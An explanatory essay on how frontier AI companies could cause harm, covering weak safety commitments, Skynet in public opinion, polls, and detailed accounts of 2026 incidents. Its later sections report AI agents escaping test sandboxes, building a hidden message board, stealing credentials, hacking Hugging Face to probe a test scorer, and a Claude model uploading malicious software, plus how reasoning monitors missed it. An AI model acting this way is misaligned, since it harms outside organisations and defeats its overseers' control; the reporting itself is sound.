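# Could a leading AI company become dangerous? Corporate control, safety promises, outside oversight and the fear of Skynet

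## How an AI company could become dangerous, and why its promises are hard to rely on

A small number of companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and the public may fairly ask, as lawmakers do, what stops one of them from doing serious harm. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), which the New York State Assembly published in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws wrote that the question of how to protect the public had become "even more urgent" after reports of AI systems cheating on tests and hacking real companies. Many people picture the danger as Skynet, the military computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, but a company can also do harm in more ordinary ways.

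A safeguard is any arrangement meant to stop a developer from causing serious harm or breaking a commitment. Examples include company charters, boards of trustees, published safety rules, laws, outside testers and employees willing to object.

### The companies and their models

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The main American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI. Federal supervision of them is light. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes a voluntary system in which the companies police themselves and perhaps one another, with President Trump's blessing. Within weeks of that blessing, however, the White House told AI companies that reporting security incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional".

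A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, able to write, program and reason across many subjects. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, explains that such a model learns its behaviour from examples instead of having it written out by its developers. When the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between its many simple processing units. The resulting model often works very well, but nobody fully understands its inner workings, so its developer finds out what it will do mainly by testing it. An AI agent is a system that uses such a model to act with limited human oversight, for instance by browsing the web, running code and operating other software through a long series of steps.

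*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, reports that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. Anthropic disclosed one of them, "Model 2", in August and had no plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A company can use such a model for its own research and programming, often before any public release or without one. Specialists call this internal deployment. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A rule that applies only on the day of a public launch therefore misses some of the danger, and perhaps the largest part.

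### Three routes to danger

A developer can lose control of its own AI system, meaning that the system acts against the developer's intentions in ways the developer cannot readily detect or stop. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" only for a more serious case, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it. Based on evidence up to December 2025, they judged that current systems lacked the abilities for that. The July escape was less severe than the case they describe, but the agents did pursue a goal by means their developer had tried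 to rule out.

Even if an AI obeys perfectly, harm could come from the people giving it orders, such as a chief executive, an employee with privileged access or a government customer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a January 2026 essay that AI companies could use their products to "brainwash their massive consumer user base", according to Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026). One company's refusal may not stop a government customer from getting AI elsewhere. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that after Anthropic refused the US Defense Department on safety grounds in early 2026, the department cut its use of Claude, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks.

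Competition can also make a company careless, even if no one means harm. Suppose a developer has planned eight weeks of safety tests, hears that a rival will launch in four, and cuts the tests in half. Bengio and colleagues warn of this pressure to put speed ahead of risk management, and people inside the industry feel it. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Employees also told Mills they fear that executives will choose profits over safety. Their fear doesn't prove that executives will do so, but these employees know things about the unreleased models that outsiders do not.

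A safeguard can block one of these routes without blocking another. Training a model to follow its developer's instructions faithfully makes loss of control less likely, but it also makes the model a more dependable tool for a chief executive who wants to misuse it. Although trustees with no financial stake have less reason to hurry a launch, they can do nothing about an agent that escapes from a test overnight or an insider whose plans they never hear of. An agreement among all developers to slow down would ease the pressure to cut corners, but would do little about a government that wants AI for surveillance.

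### The commitment problem

Developers reassure people largely through promises, above all the promise to pause if a model turns out to be too dangerous. This promise is easy to make because the model that would trigger it does not exist yet, and making it immediately earns the company goodwill with regulators, customers and recruits. Pausing is harder when the time comes, because the company has already paid for the model and rivals are close behind.

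Anthropic's best-known promise followed this course. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 made "if-then" commitments: if a model passed a set level of dangerous ability, the company had to have stricter protections in place. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind. Anthropic dropped that requirement in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. The company's own account of the change (Anthropic, 2026) adds that its tests could not clearly establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company acting alone might find the protections for the highest levels impossible to build. These are serious reasons, since a promise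 that can't be kept gives no protection. Still, Anthropic rewrote the rule before its models reached the levels at which it would have been hardest to keep.

A credible commitment is a promise others can rely on because breaking it would cost the promiser more than keeping it. People need such commitments wherever "trust is essential but hard to establish", as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) puts it, with treaties and contracts as examples. A simple condition captures the idea. A company that weighs only its own advantage will keep a promise when

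G < q × P

where G is the gain from breaking the promise, q is the chance that someone catches the breach, and P is the total penalty if they do: fines, damages, lost customers, departing staff, a ruined reputation. The numbers below are invented, and the sums are in billions of dollars. A company has promised to hold back a model that fails a safety test, and it is considering a quiet release.

| Invented case | G | q | P | q × P | Result |
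|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little outside scrutiny | 4 | 0.3 | 10 | 3 | Breaks the promise |
| Inspectors double the chance of detection | 4 | 0.6 | 10 | 6 | Keeps it |
| The prize triples | 12 | 0.6 | 10 | 6 | Breaks it |
| The prize triples and detection is certain | 12 | 1.0 | 10 | 10 | Breaks it |
| The prize triples and the penalty rises to 25 | 12 | 0.6 | 25 | 15 | Keeps it |

Dividing both sides by P shows that the chance of detection must be above G/P for a promise to hold. In the first case that is 4/10, or 40 per cent. Once the gain exceeds the penalty, the required chance rises above 100 per cent, so no amount of inspection is enough without a heavier penalty or a smaller gain. This matters for AI because the gain may be enormous. In his essay, Amodei put it at "literally trillions of dollars per year" and called it a trap, since so large a gain makes any restraint hard to impose.

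The chance of detection may be low. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether developers comply with their own safety policies, and no standard external audits. Vague thresholds lower the chance further, because an outsider cannot tell that a company has crossed a threshold if nobody knows where it is. They also leave room for managers to read an unclear result as a pass, which they have a reason to do if declaring a model dangerous means a costly pause. And a company can escape most of the penalty by openly changing the promise before it falls due, because it then gets some bad press but has committed no breach that could be punished.

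Competition increases the gain, G. The Axios report on the July escape likened the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. For a developer deciding alone, G includes the business it would lose to a competitor that does not pause. If everyone paused together, that part would disappear. "Pacing the Frontier" therefore asked for government help and did not promise that its signers would stop on their own. But a joint pause brings back the problem of detection, since every developer would need some way to check on the others.

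The formula leaves out conscience, error and fear of the harm itself. Some people keep their word even when they lose by it. A company may also break a commitment without knowing it because its tests missed a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes such misses more likely. Executives could be harmed by a catastrophe too, so a launch that might cause one is worth less to them than its revenue suggests. That fear deters them somewhat less if they believe a rival will take the same risk anyway.

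A company's motives are hard to judge from outside. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety". The delay had drawbacks for OpenAI, and conscience or fear may explain it. So may a calculation of the company's own interests, because the July escape had put OpenAI under close watch and made a second failure more damaging.

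### Four questions to put to any safeguard

If a company's promises are weak assurance, much depends on whether anyone else can enforce them. Developers have set up several arrangements that might help. Under nonprofit control, an organisation with no owners who profit from it appoints and can remove a commercial company's directors, as the OpenAI Foundation does at OpenAI. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of those its conduct affects. OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both examples. In a trust, trustees hold powers for a purpose or for other people, not for their own profit. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the company's seven directors. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and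 what it will do if a model has them.

Four questions help in judging these arrangements, as well as laws, courts and outside testers: who holds the power, what they can see, what they can stop, and who can remove them or change the rule.

The person with the title does not always make the decision. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that at OpenAI, the chief executive or a designated alternative makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own thresholds, but it has to choose to step in. Stokel-Walker also found that Anthropic's prospectus for its November 2026 stock market listing does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model.

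The value of q depends on what overseers can see. Directors who hear only from the managers they supervise will learn of a breach only when those managers choose to mention it. Outsiders know even less. The law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" because the law requires companies to publish so little.

Even a committee that can block a public launch may have no say over training or over what a model does inside the company. These gaps mattered little when a developer's best model was the one it sold.

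OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman and used it in November 2023. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and four days later Altman was back, while most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving. Companies can also change their safety rules. Anthropic lists four versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect between February and May 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed in July. Revision may well improve a policy, and Anthropic has always presented this one as a document it would revise, but this means Anthropic can rewrite the rules meant to restrain it.

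## The Skynet story and its effect on public concern

Few people outside the AI industry have read a developer's safety rules, but far more have seen *The Terminator*, the 1984 James Cameron film that introduced Skynet, or its 1991 sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day*. The films are a poor guide to how an AI system might escape its developer's control, but a better one to how a company and a government might let that happen.

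### The plot

A company called Cyberdyne Systems builds Skynet for the commanders of America's nuclear forces. In the first film, Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, describes it as a defence computer "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all". Skynet comes to regard all humans as a threat, including those on its own side, and starts a nuclear war. Its machines then hunt the survivors. When the survivors begin to win, it sends a cyborg, the Terminator, back to 1984 to kill Sarah Connor, whose son will lead them.

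The sequel describes the years before the war. Miles Dyson, an engineer at Cyberdyne, develops a revolutionary microprocessor by studying the damaged chip of the first Terminator. Cyberdyne becomes the largest supplier of military computers. The air force puts them in its stealth bombers, which fly perfectly without crews, and Congress pays for Skynet. The system goes online on 4 August 1997 and takes over decisions about strategic defence from humans. It learns fast, and at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August it becomes self-aware. Its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet fires missiles at Russia because it expects Russia to strike back at the United States, and three billion people die.

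People make most of the decisions that lead to this. Cyberdyne copies a device that its engineers don't fully understand. Because the company's computers have a good record of flying bombers, the government trusts them with the nuclear arsenal, a far more dangerous job, and keeps no reliable way to switch the system off. Dyson learns where his work is heading only when Sarah Connor and her allies burst into his home. He then helps them destroy his work, but this only delays Skynet. In the third film, from 2003, a military software developer acquires Cyberdyne's patents and builds it.

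### What the films get wrong about loss of control, and what they get right

Skynet attacks almost as soon as it becomes conscious. Researchers who fear loss of control don't think an AI has to be conscious to be dangerous, just as a chess program doesn't have to be conscious to win. Their concern starts with training, which adjusts a model until it scores well on the tasks its developer sets. The score only approximates what the developer wants, so a model can learn to pursue the score itself, or something else that happened to go with it. While the model is weak, pursuing the wrong goal may cause nothing worse than a bad answer, but a more capable model can find ways to reach that goal that nobody thought to block.

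In the film, Skynet also becomes self-aware at a particular minute, which an operator could in principle notice. According to the researchers, there may be no such moment with a real model, because its abilities grow over months of training and a mistaken goal may stay hidden until the model meets a situation its testers never tried.

The argument also doesn't require AI to be hostile. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) compares AI agents to the genies of old stories, who grant a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. In April 2026, an agent ran into a problem during a routine task and deleted a company's database along with all its backups. Another agent got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. Ill will doesn't explain either case, or the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that were trying to do well on a test.

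The films come closest to the researchers' argument when the operators try to switch Skynet off. A system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to keep running, because it can't reach the goal once it is switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has long illustrated this with a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it's dead. Skynet's counterattack follows the same logic on a much larger scale. For real systems, though, this part of the argument is mainly a prediction about what might happen as they become more capable. An agent that deletes a database has used means nobody wanted, but it hasn't fought off people trying to stop it.

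In the films, Skynet can destroy the world because the government has given it the missiles. An agent can do serious harm with much less, and Raghavan and Schneier point out that today's agents work with real accounts and credentials. People who take the films literally might mistakenly think that keeping AI away from nuclear weapons is enough.

AI weapons are still a sensible concern. Kellman and Bahr (2026) recall in an Associated Press article, *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*, that General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke in 2016 of "the Terminator conundrum", meaning technology that can make life-or-death decisions and carry them out before people have agreed on the rules. Cameron told an interviewer in 2023 that the weaponization of AI was "the biggest danger" because "you have no ability to de-escalate."

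The robot soldiers are probably the most misleading part of the Skynet story. An AI system can act through any computer it can reach, or through people it pays or deceives, and it can run many copies of itself at once. Someone who expects robots as the warning sign could overlook a model acting inside its developer's own data centre. The story also sets one machine against all of humanity, so it leaves out the executive or general whose AI does exactly what he says.

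### How 22 July 2026 became "Skynet Day"

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026. The following Sunday, Kellman and Bahr wrote that "Skynet Day" was "the new shorthand for July 22, 2026", the day after the disclosure. They didn't say who coined the phrase. Other news outlets carried their article under the same headline, so the label reached a much larger audience.

Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, had already written on X that he had told his staff to remember the moment as "the first true AI safety incident". Kellman and Bahr add that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand". The July agents had no weapons and no plan against humanity, but like Skynet, they did something their makers had not foreseen, outside the place where their makers meant to keep them.

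Before then, people were already using the name for things that had little to do with the films. Kellman and Bahr quote a Reddit user who applied it to Lavender, an Israeli military system that ranks people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. The Israeli military says that its analysts and senior officers examine the targets independently. If that check is weak, the fault lies with people who rely too readily on a machine's ranking, and calling the system "Skynet" tends to obscure their responsibility.

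### What Americans fear, according to the polls

Pollsters have found wide concern about AI catastrophe, but how much they find depends heavily on what they ask. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) measured how concerned people were. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll that asked how great people thought the danger was. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll by the magazine The Argument, taken before the July break-in, that asked voters whether extinction was likely. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports what people told the polling centre AP-NORC they wanted from the government.

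| Poll | Date in 2026 | People asked | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument (Jain) | 29 May to 3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% said it was likely |
| Politico (Landymore) | September | Over 2,000 adults | The chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two thirds said at least "moderate"; 17% were "almost certain" |
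| AP-NORC (Ortutay and Sanders) | 24 to 28 September | 2,140 adults | The importance of the government keeping AI under human control | About 80% said extremely or very important |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Adults nationwide | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat |

People can be concerned about something they consider unlikely, as those who buy fire insurance are, so the jump from 27 to 73 per cent should not be read as the effect of one frightening summer. A commenter in *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, made a similar complaint about the polling firm YouGov's question on how concerned people are that AI will end the human race. Some may answer with the probability in mind, while others may mean only that extinction would be terrible.

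Comparing answers to the same question over time avoids some of this trouble. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61 per cent for liberals and 44 per cent for conservatives. *The Terminator* is a weak explanation for this change because both groups had known the film for decades. News and party politics are more likely causes.

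*Terminator* may still shape what people imagine when they answer poll questions about AI. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted by Ortutay and Sanders, mentioned the film by name and said, "People relate to that," but his greatest worry about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. An ordinary national poll can't measure the film's own influence. To do that, researchers would have to show *Terminator* images to some randomly chosen people, show the rest something neutral, and compare their answers.

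Most people seem to worry more about humans misusing AI than about a machine uprising. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous agents harming humanity. 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3 per cent had a lot. In May, 78 per cent of adults had told CBS News (2026) that AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, although 71 per cent also thought the companies were trying to advance science and medicine. Distrust extends to companies that use AI but don't develop it. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* cites a survey by Bentley University and Gallup in which 27 per cent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

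The public's preferred answer to this distrust is outside enforcement. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. But in The Argument's poll, only 6 per cent of voters named AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. A politician who read those results before July would have seen little to gain from fighting the industry.

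### Does talk of Skynet help or hurt?

Some critics think that talk of extinction mostly serves the companies. *Екзистенційні страхи формують дебати щодо штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article on how existential fears shape the AI debate, sets out their case. A company that warns its product might end the world is also telling investors and customers that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Such warnings helped companies recruit in the early years, because many sought-after researchers wanted to work where managers took the risk seriously. In July 2026, Anthropic drew on these fears in a World Cup advertisement, which showed a burning house and rows of gravestones before it turned hopeful.

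Warnings that AI can't be controlled can also give a company an excuse for its own mistakes. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argues that the July break-in was a failure of the sandbox, the closed environment where OpenAI was testing its models. If the company can present the break-in as proof that nobody can contain AI, people will pay less attention to how carelessly it ran the test. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute compares the episode to a 2000 wildfire in New Mexico, which began when officials went ahead with a controlled burn despite the wind forecast. She blames the people who trained the models to be persistent and make their own decisions, then failed to build a secure place to test them.

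Many critics therefore object to the language of revolt. After researchers published an analysis of 70,000 of the agents' messages, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the story as one of "brave comrades" and civilizations that rise and fall. Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) describes the backlash, in which the neuroscientist Anil Seth said that agents follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope", and the economist Christian Catalini said that the real cause was their training. Ahmed (2026) worries more generally in *'Going rogue'* that metaphors meant to explain the risk may make it harder to understand.

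Retelling can distort the facts. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told television audiences that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, hired a worker online to solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots, and falsely told the worker it had poor eyesight. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) calls Harari's account "wildly misleading". The account leaves out the help that human testers gave the model.

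These are good reasons to describe incidents precisely, but they don't settle how dangerous the systems are. The same analysis found agents recruiting one another and handing out assignments, which water doesn't do. An agent can do this without any sense of comradeship if training has made it good at getting past obstacles. Mitchell's wildfire example also supports the other side. The officials were to blame because they lit a fire and lost control of it, and a stronger wind would have made their mistake worse. In the same way, a developer can be negligent while its AI is also out of control.

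The charge of self-interest has limits too, because a company may profit from a claim that is true, and people with no AI product to sell have made the same claim. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell led the signatories of a 2023 letter that asked for a pause in developing the most powerful systems. In September 2026 a researcher left Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives", which is bad publicity for the company. Critics answer that researchers also have a motive to believe the warnings, since the danger would make their work the most important in the world. The public mostly accepts the warnings as sincere, and only 26 per cent of those in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders were making them as a marketing stunt.

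Other critics fear that politicians preoccupied with the risk of AI ending the world will neglect its effects on jobs and the environment, or its use for mass surveillance. Sarah Myers West, who helps run the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, wants people who predict catastrophe to explain how it would happen and what could prevent it. That is a fair demand, and meeting it would improve the warnings.

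The public, however, still seems to hold both fears. In the AP-NORC poll, about as many people wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers as wanted AI kept under human control. Congress has less room for both concerns than voters do, because it can pass only so many bills. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligent AI, and two members of the House introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" after the July break-in. Neither bill offers much to workers whose employers use AI to monitor them. But the safeguards that would catch a dangerous model, such as inspections and a duty to report incidents, could also expose more familiar abuses if lawmakers wrote them broadly enough.

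Others think ridicule did more damage. If every warning about loss of control reminds people of Arnold Schwarzenegger, an official who takes it seriously risks looking foolish, and safeguards come late. *Rogue AI aren't science fiction anymore*, from The Verge's newsletter The Stepback, describes how people dismissed such fears as speculative for years. Kellman and Bahr write that July was "a told-you-so moment" for researchers who had given those warnings. Ridicule is still politically useful, and President Trump, among others, has dismissed talk of existential danger as a way of rejecting new rules.

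It is harder to say how much delay the film itself caused. Sceptics had better reasons than embarrassment to doubt the warning, since Bengio and his co-authors judged that even the systems of late 2025 were not yet capable of the gravest kind of loss of control. The warning was also heard despite the ridicule. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts that in 2023 many of the field's leading figures signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". Governments had therefore been plainly warned three years before the break-in, and the film is not solely to blame for how they responded.

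### Stories as training data

Science fiction may also affect how AI systems behave. A language model learns by predicting text, including novels, film scripts and decades of argument about whether AI will turn on its makers, and from this text it learns how AI characters usually behave. When someone then tells the model that it is an AI about to be shut down, one plausible continuation is to act as those characters do, so a model could act like Skynet without having the same goals.

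In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why*, which gives evidence that training a model on text about AI can also improve its behaviour. Older Claude models behaved better after training on stories in which AIs behave well, and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas also helped, cutting its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training directly on cases that resembled the test raised the model's score on it but didn't improve its results in separate audits, apparently because the model had learned little beyond how to handle that kind of test.

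The experiments support the idea that stories can change what a model does in situations the stories don't cover. They don't show how much harm *The Terminator* and its many imitators have done, because the experiments added good examples rather than removing bad ones. A model that behaves well in a fictional dilemma also may not do so during a long programming job that looks nothing like a story about AI.

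## What developers did when their AI systems broke out of tests

OpenAI's staff had several chances between May and July 2026 to stop the agents that carried out the Hugging Face break-in, the event behind "Skynet Day". The staff's conduct is more useful for judging the company than the agents' actions, which are what people remember. The fullest account is OpenAI's own, in a long technical report and a shorter article, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both published on 26 August.

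OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym. It runs such tests to learn what a model could do if misused, and it switches off the usual filters to measure the model's full ability. The agents' sandboxes were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved before the incident. Some of those 198 were unintentionally impossible to solve.

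### The chances OpenAI missed

The trouble started in training, weeks before the test. On 12 May an agent needed a file that OpenAI had left out by accident, so it posted a note in shared software that agents used to install programs, asking for the file. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the software became a message board. By 26 May agents had also found a way to reach the internet through it. Around then a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the board and noticed internet access that the rules didn't allow. OpenAI doesn't identify the team in its article or explain why the warning went no further.

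A better chance came a month later. On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the shared software, and the next day a monitoring tool alerted staff that something was scanning OpenAI's internal research network. The responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using the software as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff could have recommended stopping the run, but advised that this was "not required".

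This is the hardest of OpenAI's decisions to defend, because the responders had already found the facts that mattered. But it is easy to imagine how they reached it, since an agent in a hacking test is supposed to hack, and seeing it probe a network can look like a sign that the test is going well.

Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the software and crashed it. Responders found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised, took the software offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. They then rebuilt it without the flaw the agents had used, which also happened to erase the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the response did not know that the board existed or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. Yet one team had seen an agent using the board in May, and responders had described it on 27 June.

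OpenAI treated the crash as a security fault, fixed it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By the early hours of 8 July, agents were on the internet again by a different route. Waiting to find out what the agents had been doing would have delayed some research. When OpenAI later imposed strict controls, it said they came "at the cost of research velocity", and the same concern may have influenced the decision to restart. OpenAI has not given its reasons for restarting in either document.

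### The attack and the week after it

OpenAI later brought in METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched were on the new message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's own forensic study, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents stole internal credentials and copied private code. The only customer content they opened was five datasets, all apparently related to hacking tests.

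Hugging Face concluded that the agents broke in to steal the answers, but METR found that they did so mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers, but their reading of a published paper led them to expect the scorer to reject any answer reached by the wrong method. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, so the attack could not have raised the agents' scores.

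Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to join it. One called it "clearly unethical". No human at OpenAI was reading this at the time. The company already had monitors, AI systems that read an agent's written reasoning and flag trouble, but had not turned them on for these tests. When it later ran its current monitors on the records, it found they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, giving staff a chance to end the attack early.

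Hugging Face detected the intrusion and contained it without help from OpenAI. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and reported the attack to law enforcement, still not knowing whose agents were responsible. Its investigators had first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked them because the filters could not tell a victim from an attacker, so they used a freely downloadable model instead.

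On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's agents were still breaking into the company's own research systems. An alert about that activity on 19 July finally led staff to begin stopping the tests. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, they asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials they had found among the agents' files, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because the attacker had stolen them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail.

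OpenAI disclosed its role the next day, in a first statement that said its security team had discovered the activity "internally" (OpenAI, 2026). That was true of the alert on 19 July, but the alert concerned OpenAI's own network, and by then Hugging Face had dealt with the attack and announced it. OpenAI also said its tests ran in a "highly isolated environment", although its staff had found two weeks earlier that someone or something had taken over part of that environment.

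OpenAI disclosed the rest in stages. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, "dodged questions" from journalists on 23 July, saying that the company was still investigating. On 5 August OpenAI staff told a security conference about the May message board. The 27 June decision appeared in the technical report three weeks later. Investigations take time, and a company that publishes early will get things wrong, but readers of the July statement could not have known that the escape followed two months of warnings.

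### OpenAI's admission and repairs

OpenAI admitted in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In an article published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". The article's wording is franker, and the facts in the report support it.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's compliance with the terms of its 2025 restructuring, argues that the hack was "foreseeable and avoidable". It quotes an OpenAI employee who said that "related incidents have been happening for a while", and it asks what the nonprofit's safety committee knew beforehand. The hack does seem to have been avoidable, because stopping the tests on 27 June or keeping them off after 5 July would probably have prevented it. It was also partly foreseeable, because staff had plenty of evidence that agents were looking for a way out and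 had found one before, though nobody at OpenAI had known of the particular flaws the agents would use in July.

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and within three days reported that it had shut down all work with the family of experimental models behind most of the attack. On 29 July it found one more copy still running. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release, and moved staff to security and safety work. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that its models would act as intended. According to Not For Private Gain, the run restarted on 28 August. Two days is a short time to gather such evidence, although OpenAI may already have had most of it.

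Among the lasting changes, a new rule for severe alerts most directly addresses the mistake of 27 June. Staff on call are now expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the test would keep running unless someone made a case for stopping it. OpenAI has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. It now requires monitors that read the model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two in the attack, uses tools in this kind of training or in tests.

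OpenAI had built its strongest safeguards for customers and had not applied all of them in its own laboratory, where it was running an unreleased and more capable model. When it later repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in the best case.

### Anthropic finds four break-ins in its records

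OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during hacking tests. An outside partner had built the tests. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the earliest case dated from April, and that the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

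While collecting records for METR in August, Anthropic's staff found a fourth break-in, from January, that the earlier search had missed. They then widened the search from about 141,000 records to 481 million and found nothing else as serious.

In July Anthropic said that the incidents were closer to operational failures and that Claude had apparently mistaken real targets for part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

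The worst of the four cases shows why. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to a public library that programmers install software from. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that none of this was real, despite strong evidence that it was. When researchers replayed the episode with clearer evidence, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence left no doubt.

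Anthropic took similar steps to OpenAI. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped some riskier training for several weeks. Most of the work had resumed by the end of August. Anthropic conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its security campaign that spring had overlooked tests, "and third-party evaluations above all".

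When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old incidents, it found that those that check a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed Mythos 5, because the model's repeated statements that the world was simulated led them to the same false conclusion. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. The result should worry OpenAI too. Its monitors did well on its own incident, but a developer that relies only on reading a model's reasoning could miss a model that has reached a false conclusion through that reasoning.

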